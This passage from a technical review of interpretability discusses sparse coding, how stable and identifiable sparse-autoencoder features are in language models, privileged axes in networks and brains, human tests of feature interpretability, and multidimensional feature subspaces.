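They split features with several meanings after training by grouping the images that activate a feature according to which parts of the network were active. On the mixed dataset, this separated birds from cars perfectly, although birds and cars are unusually easy to tell apart. The split was designed to leave the model's top prediction unchanged, so you can't tell from ordinary accuracy whether a feature has one meaning or several. Splitting instead improved how the model ranked the classes below its top prediction. On ImageNet, when the model had to list enough classes to include the right one 88% of the time, the split version's lists were only 66% as long.

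A feature's name can also be right for one comparison but wrong in general. QPM distinguishes two similar blackbirds, the bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird, with a feature that seems to detect the bronzed cowbird's red eye. Among images of those two species, the feature's value rises by almost four times its average when annotators marked a red eye. Across all 200 species, it is much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responds to other things. "Red eye" therefore fits the cowbird comparison, but it may be the wrong explanation when the same feature appears in another bird's list.

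## What changes when the activity is sparse instead of the weights?

The methods described so far limit how many features each neuron or class uses. *Sparse coding* instead limits how many features are active on each image. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published its best-known version in 1996 to explain why neurons in V1 respond to edges. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to apply the same idea to language models.

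### The same product with different contents

In the linear model, the effective filters of all the neurons form the product $VW$, kernels times feature weights. Sparse coding factors the data in the same way:

$$X = DZ$$

Each column of $X$ is one image patch, written as a list of pixel values. Each column of the *dictionary* $D$ is a pattern of the same size. Each column of $Z$ is the *code* for one patch, a list of activities that give the amount of each pattern in it. As before, mixing leaves the product $DZ$ unchanged, and a penalty on the absolute activities can distinguish between the equivalent choices of $D$ and $Z$.

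| | Sparse readout | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| One column of the data | A neuron's filter | An image patch or a token |
| Shared patterns | Kernels | Dictionary |
| Sparse numbers | Feature weights | Activities |
| Source of more examples | More neurons | More images or text |

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) applies this product to language models, where each column holds the model's activations at one token (a word or part of a word). If a story mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window, a model about to predict "burglary" needs both clues. Its activations at that token might be the sum of a footprint pattern and a window pattern.

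The last row of the table matters for the uniqueness theorems. A sparse autoencoder often trains on a billion tokens or more, far more examples than there are neurons in any of the recordings.

Sparse weights depend on differences between neurons, whereas sparse activity depends on the structure of the images, so a model can have either without the other. In the earlier example with two perpendicular filters and white-noise images, each neuron's readout weights are one-hot, but both features are active on every image. Rotating the kernels leaves the average total activity at 1.60, so a penalty on activity couldn't determine which kernels to use. If instead every image contains either an edge or a uniform patch, and every neuron responds to both, the weights are no longer sparse, but the activity penalty is lower for the edge and brightness kernels (1 per image) than for the single-pixel kernels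 (1.41).

Even with sparse autoencoders, Zhao notes, we can't reliably separate two features that are always active on the same tokens unless we make further assumptions.

### Edges and waves

A patch of 12 × 12 pixels consists of 144 numbers. The 144 principal components of a collection of photographs span the space of patches, so they can rebuild any patch exactly. So can 144 sparse-coding patterns, as long as none is a combination of the others. The principal components are waves that extend across the patch, while the patterns that Olshausen and Field found resemble short edges, each at one place and one orientation, much like the stimuli that many V1 neurons prefer.

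A strip of eight pixels shows why sparsity favours localised patterns. Suppose one pixel has the value 1 and the rest are 0. If each pattern in the dictionary is a single pixel, only one pattern is active, with an activity of 1. If the patterns are eight perpendicular square waves of length 1, all eight are active, at 0.35 or −0.35. The absolute values of the activities add up to 1 for the pixels and 2.83 for the waves.

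The comparison reverses for a uniformly bright strip, because one of the waves is constant and matches the strip exactly. So the penalty has no built-in preference for localised patterns. It leads to edges because a patch of a photograph usually contains only a few of them.

Without a penalty, even the principal components need an extra condition to single them out. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear autoencoder with fewer patterns than pixels. If we train it only to rebuild its input, it finds the subspace of the leading principal components, but any invertible mixing of the patterns rebuilds the input equally well. To get the components themselves, we can make the patterns perpendicular and also train the network to rebuild the input from the first pattern alone, from the first two, and so on. Ranking the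 patterns by how much they help therefore produces waves rather than the edges that sparse activity produces.

### A dictionary chosen before the recording

Sparse coding can also supply the features for a model of neurons. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) learned a dictionary of patterns from natural photographs. It contained corners, curves and spots as well as edges, because sparse coding yields more varied patterns when the dictionary is larger than it needs to be. They used 24 of these patterns as fixed kernels in networks that predicted the responses of V1 neurons in two macaques.

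The monkeys saw up to 9,500 black-and-white shapes. A separate network, with one convolutional layer and a linear readout, predicted each neuron's responses. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured responses for the 781 neurons from the first monkey.

| Kernels | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 24 from sparse coding, fixed | 0.453 |
| 9 learned from the recordings | 0.448 |
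| 4 learned from the recordings | 0.414 |
| Striped patches and centre-surround spots, fixed | 0.395 |
| Striped patches, fixed | 0.377 |

The difference between the first two rows isn't statistically significant, but the fixed version had only about half as many parameters to fit. Its accuracy also fell less with an eighth of the training images, by 33% compared with 39% for the nine learned kernels.

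The learned kernels were noisy and hard to interpret, while the most important fixed kernels for a neuron were recognisable curves and edges. The fixed kernels look clean because of the photographs, and would look just as clean in a model of neurons that had nothing to do with curves, so only prediction can show that they suit these neurons. They predict better than striped patches, which are equally easy to read. The gap was largest for neurons that an earlier study had classified as selective for complex shapes (0.408 against 0.319), and smaller for neurons that respond well to simple bars and edges (0.424 against 0.389).

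We can't infer from the prediction scores which fixed kernels a neuron uses. Wu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of 24 kernels from a pool of 35, and the correlation averaged 0.445 and varied little between sets. The sets must sometimes have lacked a neuron's most important kernel, so the remaining kernels could evidently make up for it.

They also tried something closer to a sparse readout, in which an algorithm picked up to ten kernels for each neuron, one at a time, from a fixed list of 512. This predicted about as well as learning the ten kernels from the recordings, with correlations of 0.364 and 0.369 respectively.

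### More patterns than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder usually has far more features than its input has dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Researchers use so many features because of the *superposition hypothesis*, which proposes that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

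The autoencoder has two layers. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature and applies a ReLU, which gives the code. The decoder multiplies the code by the dictionary to rebuild the activations. Templeton and colleagues trained both layers to reduce the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the activities. They multiplied each activity in the penalty by the length of its pattern to fix the scale. A popular alternative, the *TopK* autoencoder, has no L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activities for each token.

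With more patterns than dimensions, a code may not be unique even if we know the dictionary. In the earlier example with three cell types, the three directions lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane. The pattern at 60 degrees equals the sum of the other two, so the codes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) rebuild the same point. Only the first code is possible if we allow one active pattern, but if we allow two, we can't tell which code is correct.

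The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest redundant group of patterns, one in which some pattern is a combination of the others. In this example the spark is 3. Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active patterns, rebuild the same point. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ patterns that adds up to zero, so those patterns form a redundant group. If the spark is greater than $2k$ (the *spark condition*), no group that small is redundant, so each point has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active patterns. In a space of $d$ dimensions, any $d+1$ patterns are redundant, so the condition can hold only if $k$ is at most $d/2$.

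The spark condition makes the codes unique when the dictionary is known. If the dictionary must also be learned, the data must be varied enough. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the theorem of Hillar and Sommer to TopK autoencoders. If two such autoencoders rebuild the data exactly with $k$ active patterns, both satisfy the spark condition, and the data include a certain set of examples, then their dictionaries must match apart from order and scale.

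For 16 patterns with three active at a time, that set has 940,800 examples. For an autoencoder with 16,384 patterns and 64 active, the required number of examples has more than 360 digits. Real autoencoders also never rebuild their input exactly, and those trained by Templeton and colleagues explained as little as 65% of the variance. The theorem shows that a unique answer is possible even with more patterns than dimensions, but it can't guarantee that two real autoencoders will agree.

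### Retraining sparse autoencoders

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should measure this agreement routinely. Explaining thousands of features takes a lot of work, and if the features change with every training run, the explanations can't be reused. Consistency matters even more when an autoencoder's training data are private, because outsiders can't check the explanations against the data.

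Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair one to one and counted a feature as shared if the cosine between the matched directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this measure, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features for the small language model Pythia-160M, and 30% of their roughly 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

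In nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. So a good explanation doesn't show that a feature will appear in other runs.

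Song and colleagues reported a higher agreement, 0.80, for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This figure is the average cosine between matched patterns, not the share of patterns that match. If 60% of the patterns matched perfectly and the rest had cosines of 0.5, the average would still be 0.80. The two papers also used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less.

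The two papers also seem to disagree about the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered known patterns much better than L1 in simulated data with 16 patterns in eight dimensions, with an average cosine of 0.97 against 0.63. One reason may be that they gave the TopK autoencoder the true number of active patterns, which nobody knows for a language model.

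A larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose's result for real activations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and compared them with other types of autoencoder. They called a feature *stable* if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappeared in at most 5%.

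| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the L1 version was more stable but less accurate. Accuracy doesn't account for the whole difference in stability. In the second and third rows, the two versions explain almost the same variance, and the L1 version's features are still more stable, though it uses nearly three times as many active features per token.

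With longer training, the share of unstable features in the TopK autoencoder fell, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. These features were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

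### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable features were random or came from mixing. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one run and measured how well these captured the unstable features in another. They captured them almost as well as the second run's own main directions did, which suggests that the runs learn different features within a shared subspace.

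This subspace is much larger than the planes in our examples. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two runs could share a subspace this large and still differ in many ways within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed the mechanism more clearly in a simulation with 100 patterns in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, the other 20 all lay in one plane, and each data point was the sum of eight patterns. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The spark condition explains the difference. Any three patterns in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, while a guarantee for eight active patterns requires a spark of at least 17.

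They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Most of the stable features disappeared, yet automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, so retraining revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across random seeds alongside reconstruction error, and treating the features as one valid description among several.

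Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones most likely to reappear in other runs to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. The resulting dictionary is more reproducible, but the method requires training several autoencoders first and drops rare features that may still be meaningful.

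### When the dictionary is stable but the codes aren't

These measures mostly compare patterns, but a researcher who wants to know what a network represents on a particular token also needs the codes to agree. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee this. They construct a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different patterns on some inputs.

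The construction places four patterns in one plane. They could be [1, 0], [0, 1], [0.8, 0.6] and [0.6, 0.8], with two allowed to be active at once. We can rebuild the point (1, 1) with an activity of 1 on each of the first two patterns, or about 0.71 on each of the last two. Two runs could therefore learn the same four patterns and still give this point codes that share no active patterns.

This dictionary violates the spark condition, but satisfying the condition wouldn't be enough in practice. Spark counts only exact redundancy, whereas real reconstructions have errors, so nearly redundant patterns can cause the same confusion. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, the *restricted isometry property*. It requires the squared length of a rebuilt point to stay close to the squared length of its code:

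$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Here $\delta$ is a small number. Perpendicular patterns of length 1 give equality with $\delta = 0$. The patterns [1, 0] and [0.8, 0.6] are much further from equality. With activities of 1 and −1, the code has a squared length of 2, but the rebuilt point (0.2, −0.6) has a squared length of only 0.4. A large change in the code therefore makes a small change in the data, which reconstruction error could hide.

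Checking every possible group of patterns is impractical for a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only groups that occur when the active patterns of two inputs are combined. They prove that if two autoencoders satisfy this weaker condition, have small reconstruction errors and meet requirements on the variety of their codes, then their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. One of the variety requirements excludes patterns that always occur together. After publication, work on a computer-checked version of the proof exposed a gap, and another of these requirements had to be strengthened.

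The remedy allows negative activities, so that one pattern in the dictionary can represent both a direction and its opposite. It also penalises violations of the length condition and replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

Nelson and colleagues measured how well codes agree by dividing the number of features active in both runs by the number active in either. If each run has 40 active features and 20 are shared, the score is 20/60, or 0.33. The table compares this overlap with the average cosine between matched patterns. Each row adds one part of the remedy.

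| Autoencoder | Simulated data: patterns | Simulated data: codes | Pythia-160M: patterns | Pythia-160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activities | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the length penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The standard autoencoder on Pythia reproduces the agreement of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues reported, but its codes overlap by only 0.40, or about 23 shared features out of 40. Two dictionaries can therefore look fairly similar while the explanation of a given token changes considerably from run to run.

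In the simulation, the full remedy almost eliminates the problem. But the simulated activities could be negative, which put the standard autoencoder at a disadvantage. A slower algorithm also found much more consistent codes from the second row's dictionaries, with an overlap of 0.91 instead of 0.49, so most of the disagreement in that row came from the simple encoder rather than the patterns.

On Pythia, allowing negative activities raised the overlap, while the other two parts lowered it. On the image network DINOv2, the length penalty raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59, but the five-step encoder reduced it to 0.36. That encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error on both networks, so better reconstruction didn't bring better agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck at different solutions, which no uniqueness theorem can prevent.

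### Single latents without sparse weights

Sparse autoencoders try to unmix a network's features after training. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when ordinary classification training would leave the features already unmixed, or at least recoverable. They assume that a few hidden variables, or *latents*, generate each image through an invertible but possibly very complicated function. The network takes the image as input, computes a layer of activities, and predicts a class from them with a linear readout.

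Suppose the true class probabilities depend on weighted sums of the latents, as in logistic regression. Let $n'$ be the number of independent weighted sums that affect them. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the layer has at least $n'$ units, the best possible network computes activities that are linear in the latents, except for any part the readout ignores.

The proof compares two classes at a time. A perfectly trained network predicts the true probability of each class. The log ratio of two of these probabilities is a weighted sum of the latents, because that is how the classes arise, and also a weighted sum of the activities, because the readout is linear. If these sums agree for enough pairs of classes, the part of the activities that the readout uses must be a linear function of the latents. With fewer than $n'$ units, the best network is generally nonlinear. In simulations with $n' = 8$,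 a nonlinear encoder performed better than a linear one when the layer had two, four or six units, and the two performed equally well with eight and ten.

A network that meets these conditions has undone the complicated function that produced the images, but its features may still be mixtures of the underlying variables. Zhou and Klindt then give two ways to go further, neither of which needs a sparse readout.

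The first uses non-negative activity and a penalty on energy, defined as the average squared activity. An L2 penalty alone can't distinguish between rotations, as we saw earlier, but requiring non-negative activity rules out rotations that would make a unit negative. Suppose two independent latents are never negative, and each has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If each unit copies one latent, the energy is 4. Rotating the units by 45 degrees also gives 4, but this isn't allowed because one unit is then proportional to the difference between the latents, which is often negative. The units can still mix the latents with positive weights, such as 0.8 and 0.6 for one unit and 0.6 and 0.8 for the other, but the energy then rises to 5.92. Energy is lowest when each unit copies a single latent, because positive weights make the average activities add up instead of cancelling.

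The theorem assumes that the layer has exactly as many units as there are latents, and that every latent matters for the classes. Within each class, the latents must be independent and follow exponential distributions, which produce many small values and a few large ones. The classes must be equally common and have equal entropy, a measure of how spread out the latents are. The theorem also fixes the average variance of the activities within a class, because otherwise the network could save energy by shrinking all the activities. Under these conditions, each unit matches one latent up to scale, although a class's readout may use every unit.

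Zhou and Klindt tested this with five latents and 100 classes, scoring the match between units and latents from 0 to 1. They used weight decay in place of an explicit energy cost. Without weight decay, only three of ten runs reached a score of 0.9 within a million training steps, while with enough of it all ten did. They then broke the assumptions one at a time. Allowing negative activities lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97. Allowing negative latents, which changes the data rather than the constraint on the units, lowered it much more, to 0.77 when a tenth of the latent values had their signs flipped and to 0.05 when half did.

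The second way allows more latents than units, provided that at most $k$ latents are nonzero on any image. The classes depend on the latents only through a smaller set of weighted sums, and the matrix that computes those sums must have a spark above $2k$. Zhou and Klindt prove that the trained layer discards exactly the same information as that matrix. The layer therefore also meets the spark condition, so each set of activities corresponds to only one sparse set of latents.

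This may explain why sparse autoencoders work, but the theorem guarantees unique latents only if we know how the layer combines them. Zhou and Klindt simulated 16 latents and eight units. Given the true combinations, an L1 method recovered the latents almost perfectly, while ordinary linear decoding could explain only about half their variance. Dictionary learning, which had to find the combinations from the activities alone, scored about 0.86 with one active latent per image and clearly lower with two or three.

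### Testing the idea on real networks and macaques

The true latents of photographs or text are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt used an indirect test. If readable units correspond to real latents, other systems should contain similar units. They gave each unit an automated interpretability score, which is high when the unit responds selectively, and then found the unit's strongest correlation with any unit in another system.

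In all 12 comparisons among four image networks, more interpretable units had closer counterparts in the other network. Three small language models showed the same pattern more weakly. The biological test used recordings from inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area, in two macaques that saw the same 3,200 images. The recordings covered 110 neurons in one monkey and 58 in the other. The correlation between a neuron's interpretability and having a counterpart in the other monkey was 0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, and neither was statistically significant.

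The results for artificial networks fit the theory, but they don't test its main assumptions. Units could score well on both measures because they respond to common, easily recognised objects, whether or not they match single latents. In the macaques, noise is another possible cause, since a neuron with a cleaner recording would look more selective and correlate more strongly with neurons in the other animal.

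## What can be read into one learned feature?

Researchers make four claims about a learned feature: a model that contains it predicts well, it reappears after retraining, people can describe it, and it corresponds to something in the brain or network under study. They usually care most about the last claim, which is also the hardest to test. The first three can all be true of a feature even if the last is false.

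For example, we can write the three filters in the earlier population with three types of neuron and two kernels as the two-pixel kernels [1, 0], [0.5, 0.87] and [−0.5, 0.87], and this time make the [1, 0] type twice as common as each of the others. Of all the pairs of unit-length kernels that predict these neurons perfectly, [1, 0] and [0, 1] have the lowest L1 penalty, 4.73 for every four neurons. The best pair of the neurons' own filters has a penalty of 5.00.

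The kernel [0, 1] therefore belongs to a perfect model, and every run that reaches the lowest penalty will find it, up to sign. It's also easy to describe as the brightness of the right-hand pixel. But no neuron in the population computes it, because both types that use it also add or subtract half of the left-hand pixel. An unrecorded cell might compute the right-hand pixel's brightness and pass it on to both types, but the fit isn't evidence that such a cell exists.

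The difference between these claims also appears in real data. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 comparison of two ways to represent words as lists of numbers, one sparse and non-negative and the other based on a relative of principal component analysis. The two predicted people's behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but in a test of how interpretable the numbers were to people, precision was 92% for the sparse version and 46% for the other.

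A model can also predict neural activity well while missing some of the computations behind it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes several networks that solve the same hard tasks and one that solves only easy tasks. The easy-task network matches the others' internal activity better than they match each other, because easy features dominate the activity in every network. A model could therefore predict an animal's neurons as well as another animal's neurons do, and still lack some important features.

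### Random directions and rotated axes

A layer with 256 features represents each position in an image with 256 numbers. Its *native axes* are the directions along which only one of these numbers changes. If the native axes are arbitrary, a random mixture of features should be as meaningful as a single feature.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) concluded that random mixtures of features are as interpretable as single features. They looked at the images that most strongly activated each. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one feature shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random mixture shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, gave similar results. They judged the resemblance by eye, from a few rows of images.

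Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted matches with named concepts instead. They used images labelled for 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures and objects, mostly pixel by pixel. For each of the 256 features in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they marked the places where the feature was in the top 0.5% of its values. They then divided the area where the marked places and a concept overlapped by the total area the two covered. If a feature marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 200, and they overlap on 20, the score is 20/280, or 0.07. They counted the feature as a detector for that concept if the score was above 0.04.

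Randomly rotating the axes reduced the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The rotation doesn't affect the network's accuracy, because the next layer can undo it. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) also reports a significant drop in a second network.

These results are compatible with those of Szegedy and colleagues. A trained layer tends to place similar images close together, so the images furthest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common. This shows that the space is well organised, but not that any axis is special. The concept count is stricter, because a direction has to respond to the same labelled concept throughout the dataset, and a second detector for that concept doesn't add to the total.

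The count is imperfect because the threshold of 0.04 is lenient and a feature can't match a concept that nobody labelled. For features in this layer that people could interpret consistently, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

Native axes can also be more interpretable than random ones without being the best. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, searched for a rotation in which only a few directions are active at each position in the image. The search used no concept labels, but the resulting axes scored higher than the native ones on interpretability measures adapted from the work of Bau and colleagues. Like Thurstone's analysts, they used sparsity to choose axes after the fit was complete.

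### Privileged axes in language models and brains

Researchers call axes *privileged* if they match something outside the network better than randomly rotated axes do. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models this way in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each unit of another model, or each small volume of a brain scan, they picked the axis that correlated with it best on some sentences, then measured the correlation on others.

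| Compared with | Randomly rotated axes | Native axes |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.052 | 0.071 |

The differences are small, but the native axes did better in all 12 comparisons in each row. They also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than random axes did. However, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better still, and by a wide margin for other models and linguistic properties.

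de Varda and colleagues also fitted readouts that predicted the linguistic properties from all the axes at once. In every model, a few axes carried more of the weight in the native basis than in random rotations. These readouts had an L2 penalty, which doesn't favour zeros, so the concentration is evidence about the axes themselves. An L1 penalty would have made this much harder to judge.

The result is surprising because these axes belong to the residual stream, the running sum that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. No nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time, so the earlier algebra gives no reason to prefer one basis. The advantage of the native axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's update separately, so training can depend on the axes even where the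 network's function doesn't.

In other networks, the nonlinearity may be enough to give individual neurons a special status. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) attributes that status in its experiments entirely to functions that act on each coordinate separately.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that such functions can force two networks to share axes. Suppose a matrix plus a constant converts the inputs of one network's ReLU layer into those of the other's, and the same is true one layer later. Suppose also that every feature's input crosses zero somewhere in the data and that the next layer uses the feature. The individual features must then match, apart from order and scale, because a ReLU leaves a crease where its input is zero. A linear map can't remove a crease, so the two networks' creases have to coincide.

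Harder tasks require a network to use more of its features in this way. If solving a task takes at least 60 such features in a layer of 100, at least 60% of that layer's axes must match. This version of the theorem assumes exact linear agreement, which real networks don't reach, but Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. The theorem would explain why features recur, but a feature that recurs in every network can still be impossible to describe.

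Similar evidence comes from perception. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found axes that were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs, and between brains and networks. According to de Varda and colleagues, the native axes in these systems come much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do. Agreement between a brain and a network is stronger evidence than agreement between two training runs, because two runs share a design and usually the same data.

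Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes matter for performance by training 180 image classifiers, pushing some towards the axes of a reference network and others away. Those pushed towards the axes were more accurate, whichever layer was involved. But the alignment score also depends on the whole population's activity, so pushing a network away from the reference could have removed useful information as well as changing the axes.

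### How well can people describe a feature?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand 767 features from nine image networks. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine that activated it least. They then had to say which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

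People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the examples were photographs. They did no better with larger networks or larger training sets, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images designed to activate the feature as strongly as possible helped less than photographs.

The 80% accuracy came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new images were also near the extremes of the feature's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the networks with images from around the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People had evidently learned what the most extreme images looked like, but not much about how the feature behaves on other images.

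Zimmermann and colleagues found that how often a feature was zero, whether at individual positions or over whole images, was at most weakly related to how well people did. A stronger relationship might be expected, because a feature that is rarely active should respond to something specific and so be easier to understand.

That result concerns sparse activity in ordinary networks, so it leaves open whether sparse readout weights help. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, people found shared patterns more often in features that a sparse final layer had selected. Both results are compatible with the view that a sparse readout can pick out clearer features, but rare activity doesn't make a feature clear.

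Using people to test features is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 features of GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. *Capability $\neq$ Interpretability* (2026) describes a later method that replaces human judgements with an automatic measure of how similar two images look. This method can score many more features, but its scores are reliable only to the extent that they agree with human judgements.

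*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) automates the descriptions too, for visual neurons in monkeys. A system that handles images and language generates a description of what a neuron responds to, then tests that description on a model that predicts the neuron's responses. According to the paper, experiments with a few thousand images may miss a neuron's best stimulus and make the neuron look less interpretable than it is. The model can be tested on far more images, but where it mispredicts the neuron, a description that fits the model will also be wrong.

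### When the subspace is the feature

Sometimes a meaningful feature has two or more dimensions, so no single axis captures it. The standard model of complex cells in V1 adds the squared outputs of two striped filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the stripes in the image line up with the first filter, the outputs are 1 and 0. If they shift by a twelfth of a cycle, the outputs are 0.87 and 0.5. The squares add up to 1 both times, so the cell responds equally to stripes of a certain width and orientation wherever the bright bars fall.

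We saw earlier that no recording can distinguish these two filters from rotated versions. For this cell, the rotated versions are equally correct, since any two perpendicular filters in the plane describe the same computation. A label such as "bright bar in the middle" would be true of one filter but wrong about the cell.

Language models contain similar structures. De Varda and colleagues mention work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in a model's activity. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced and we choose an axis that points towards Monday.

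| Day | Position along the Monday axis |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

This feature is highest for Monday, but it has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, so the label "Monday feature" would describe only its peak. Turning the axis by a seventh of a circle would give an equally good "Tuesday feature". Moving from one day to the next means changing both coordinates of the plane together.

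*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that networks trained on video also represent the direction of motion in a circular form. The circle is spread over many dimensions, and changing the represented direction took coordinated changes to many of them, so changing one feature at a time would be a poor test of such a representation.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, give a theory in which we can recover only groups of dimensions, or *blocks*. In the simplest case, each hidden factor changes its own set of pixels, and no factor can be split into parts that change separate pixels. If a learned model has the same number of factors, and each also acts on separate pixels, it recovers the true factors under some technical conditions. They match only up to the order of the blocks and an invertible change within each block.

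For two patterned balls that never overlap, the blocks are the balls' positions. Moving a ball sideways changes many of the same pixels as moving it up, so the theory doesn't split its position into two axes. Horizontal and vertical coordinates describe the position, and so do a distance and an angle. Matthes and colleagues also relax the separate-pixel condition to allow some shadows and overlaps. Like the sparse-readout theorems, these results depend on assumptions about the system that a good fit can't verify, but they don't require the factors to be statistically independent.

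### Plotting responses in the subspace

If only the subspace is meaningful, we can report the subspace and show how the neuron responds within it. Wingert, Parida and colleagues (2024) did this for neurons in ferret auditory cortex in *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits*. They played thousands of short natural sounds and fitted a network with three layers shared among the neurons at each recording site, plus a separate readout for each neuron.

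They then calculated how a small change in each part of the sound would change the predicted response. This derivative acts as a filter, and because the model is nonlinear, the filter changes from moment to moment. Principal component analysis reduced the thousands of filters for each neuron to an average of seven, which captured 90% of their variance. These filters span the neuron's *tuning subspace*.

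Wingert and colleagues calculated each sound's position in the subspace and plotted the average response at each position as a surface. A new model given only these positions predicted the neurons' responses almost as well as the full network. When they restricted it to a weighted sum of the positions, it did only about as well as a standard model with a single filter. The shape of the surface therefore matters as much as the list of filters.

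This approach avoids much of the problem with mixing. The derivative depends only on the model's predictions, so mixing the features inside the network can't change it. The principal components are still a somewhat arbitrary choice of axes, but rotating them only rotates the plot and doesn't change the response to any sound.

The plots also separate a shared subspace from a shared function. Neurons at the same site had more similar subspaces than neurons at different sites, with median scores of 0.50 and 0.39. Yet the responses of neurons at the same site had a median correlation of only about 0.1, because the neurons responded in different regions of the subspace. (The score itself adds up correlations between individual filters, so it isn't completely independent of the axes. Two neurons with the same plane, but with axes 45 degrees apart, wouldn't get a perfect score.)

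### What a single picture hides

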